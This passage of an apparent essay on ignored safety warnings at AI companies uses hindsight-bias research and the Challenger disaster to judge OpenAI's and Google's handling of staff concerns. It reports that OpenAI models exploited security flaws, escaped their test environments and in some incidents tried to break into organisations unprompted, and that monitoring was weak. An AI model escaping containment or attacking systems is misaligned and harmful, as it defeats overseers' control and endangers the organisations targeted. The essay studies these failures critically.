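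There is almost no evidence that Achiam's warning changed what Musk did. Musk did not build AGI at Tesla in the years after their argument, but Tesla's financial trouble is a simpler explanation than a change of heart. In 2023 he founded xAI, joining the kind of race that Achiam had called reckless.

OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release in 2026 were what the two employees might have hoped for, and they came after the emails, so the emails could have influenced them. But OpenAI had the emails for months and slowed down only after the attack. It would very probably have responded to the attack in the same way even without the emails.

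### Hindsight

The 2026 emails look far more impressive than they would have if nothing had gone wrong. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of what came before it. A medical journal reprinted the paper in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

In the first, students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Every student saw the same four possible outcomes and estimated the probability of each. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read an added final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one, and for three of these groups the sentence was false.

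Students who did not know the outcome of the Gurkha war gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students thought an outcome was more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The reported outcome also changed which facts the students considered important. One statement in the passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11.

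In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and then tried to answer as if they had not known it, but the outcome still raised their estimates by an average of 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not, so they expected other people to have foreseen what they themselves had learned only afterwards.

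FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failed ones. The successful attempt, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, a moderately large effect. The second experiment is the most relevant here because people judging OpenAI's executives have to set aside what they know about the attack.

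Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Hindsight bias is a reason to be careful about concluding that the company should have seen the attack coming. The signs are easy to pick out now, but at the time they would have been mixed in with many other odd test results, most of which presumably led to nothing.

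But the bias does not entirely excuse the executives. Fischhoff's students overestimated what people could have foreseen, whereas the two employees put their concern in writing before the attack. 杨 counts more than ten incidents involving OpenAI's systems, including some in which the systems tried to break into organisations without being told to. The employees were probably right about the monitoring, because bad luck could explain one escape but is unlikely to explain that many incidents.

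The bias also works against the Bard reviewers, who get less credit than they might because nobody has reported an injury. Two warnings based on equally good evidence deserve equal credit, whatever happened next.

### The *Challenger* launch

Outsiders have never been able to investigate a warning at an AI company as fully as the US government investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

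Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had objected the night before. Forecasts put the overnight temperature as low as 18°F (−8°C), and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal the joint too slowly. In a conference call with NASA, they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest their O-rings had been on any earlier flight.

The transcripts in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident show how that advice failed. George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to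 take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol told NASA it could launch.

The engineers' warning was correct and reached people who could act on it. It even changed the decision for part of the evening, since Hardy would not have launched if Thiokol had maintained its objection.

Lund later explained that Thiokol usually had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night it felt it had to prove the motor would fail, and it could not. Boisjoly had no figures for how much more dangerous the cold would be. An employee with a few worrying test results about an AI model is in much the same position. The effect of such a warning may depend less on how good it is than on whether the company requires proof of safety or proof of danger.

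Thiokol's objections also stopped partway up NASA's hierarchy. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at the Marshall centre, told the centre's director about them but decided not to tell the shuttle programme's manager at the Johnson centre. The Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision were "highly unlikely" to have launched if they had known all the facts. Its members may have been too confident because they knew about the explosion, but they had also questioned managers from both NASA and Thiokol about the night before the launch. An inquiry with similar powers could find out whether Google's committee would have delayed Bard if it had read the reviewers' recommendation.

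#### Vaughan's explanation

The usual lesson of *Challenger* is that managers knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same idea. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the disaster had looked like a case of "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

After years of work on the archive, Vaughan (2004) changed her mind and concluded in *Theorizing disaster* that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". Many of the actions that the Commission had described as rule violations turned out to follow NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review, though to outsiders it sounded like a decision to ignore a safety limit.

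Vaughan found that NASA had gradually come to accept damage to the O-rings. After a flight, engineers would find damage, treat it as a possible danger, analyse it, and conclude that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle would fly again. Each safe return made the next decision easier, until damage that nobody had expected when the shuttle was designed seemed routine. She called this the normalization of deviance. Managers and engineers had made these decisions together, and the engineers who objected on the last night had drawn up many of the earlier risk assessments.

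She also found that hindsight had shaped the official evidence. Fifteen working engineers were on the call, but the Commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. The public record of the AI disputes has a similar gap. Reporters have quoted the two OpenAI employees who thought the monitoring was poor, but not colleagues who may have thought it was good enough.

In Vaughan's account, tight budgets and a demanding timetable shaped what everyone at NASA regarded as normal, so managers did not have to choose consciously between the schedule and safety. Boisjoly disliked this explanation and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because he had seen the danger and said so under the same pressure as everyone else, so the culture did not make the decision inevitable.

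A similar gradual acceptance of risk may have happened at OpenAI. If models had escaped their test environments before without doing harm, staff could have come to see small escapes as normal. But Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to help her distinguish gradual acceptance from neglect, and nothing comparable is public for OpenAI. The executives' answer about the release date in 2026 sounds more like the simple choice that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for NASA. But this is a single reply without the surrounding discussions, and Vaughan had learned from NASA's memos how misleading that can be.

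### A pattern of ignored warnings

Critics of the companies can reply that the counterfactual test is too strict. A company could ignore twenty warnings, none of them decisive alone, and the pattern would still show that it did not take safety seriously. NASA's history supports this. No single earlier flight with damaged O-rings caused the loss of Challenger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced it to years in which managers failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk.

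Several ignored warnings can be much stronger evidence than one that a company is careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company ignores 80% of serious warnings and a careful one ignores 40%. One ignored warning is then twice as likely to come from the careless company. Five in a row are 32 times as likely, if each warning is handled independently. Someone who was 50% sure that the company was careless would then be 97% sure.

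That calculation assumes that the five were a fair sample and had separate causes. If only ignored warnings become public, a careful company with enough staff will also produce five, and the reader should stay at 50%. OpenAI's cases were also not entirely separate, because many of the same executives were involved in them. NASA's history is another reason for caution, because even an organisation famous for ignoring its engineers had sometimes listened to them. Vaughan notes that the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had earlier won a two-month delay.

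Similarities between the cases are therefore better evidence of a pattern than the number of cases. In 2024 OpenAI staff complained that the company had fixed GPT-4o's launch date before it had the test results. In 2026 executives reportedly gave the release date as their reason for not slowing the tests. These complaints came two years apart and concerned different models, but both were about a launch date that limited testing when it should have depended on the results. This makes it more likely than not that OpenAI habitually put its schedule first, at least until the attack. Evidence against this includes the staged release of GPT-2 and the review that Murati insisted on for GPT-4 Turbo. At Google, the cases of Bard and the Gemini image generator are similar enough to suggest the same habit, but the evidence comes mostly from unnamed employees.

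A full list of serious objections and what managers did about each would be a much better test. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board and Google's review council presumably have the records to make one.
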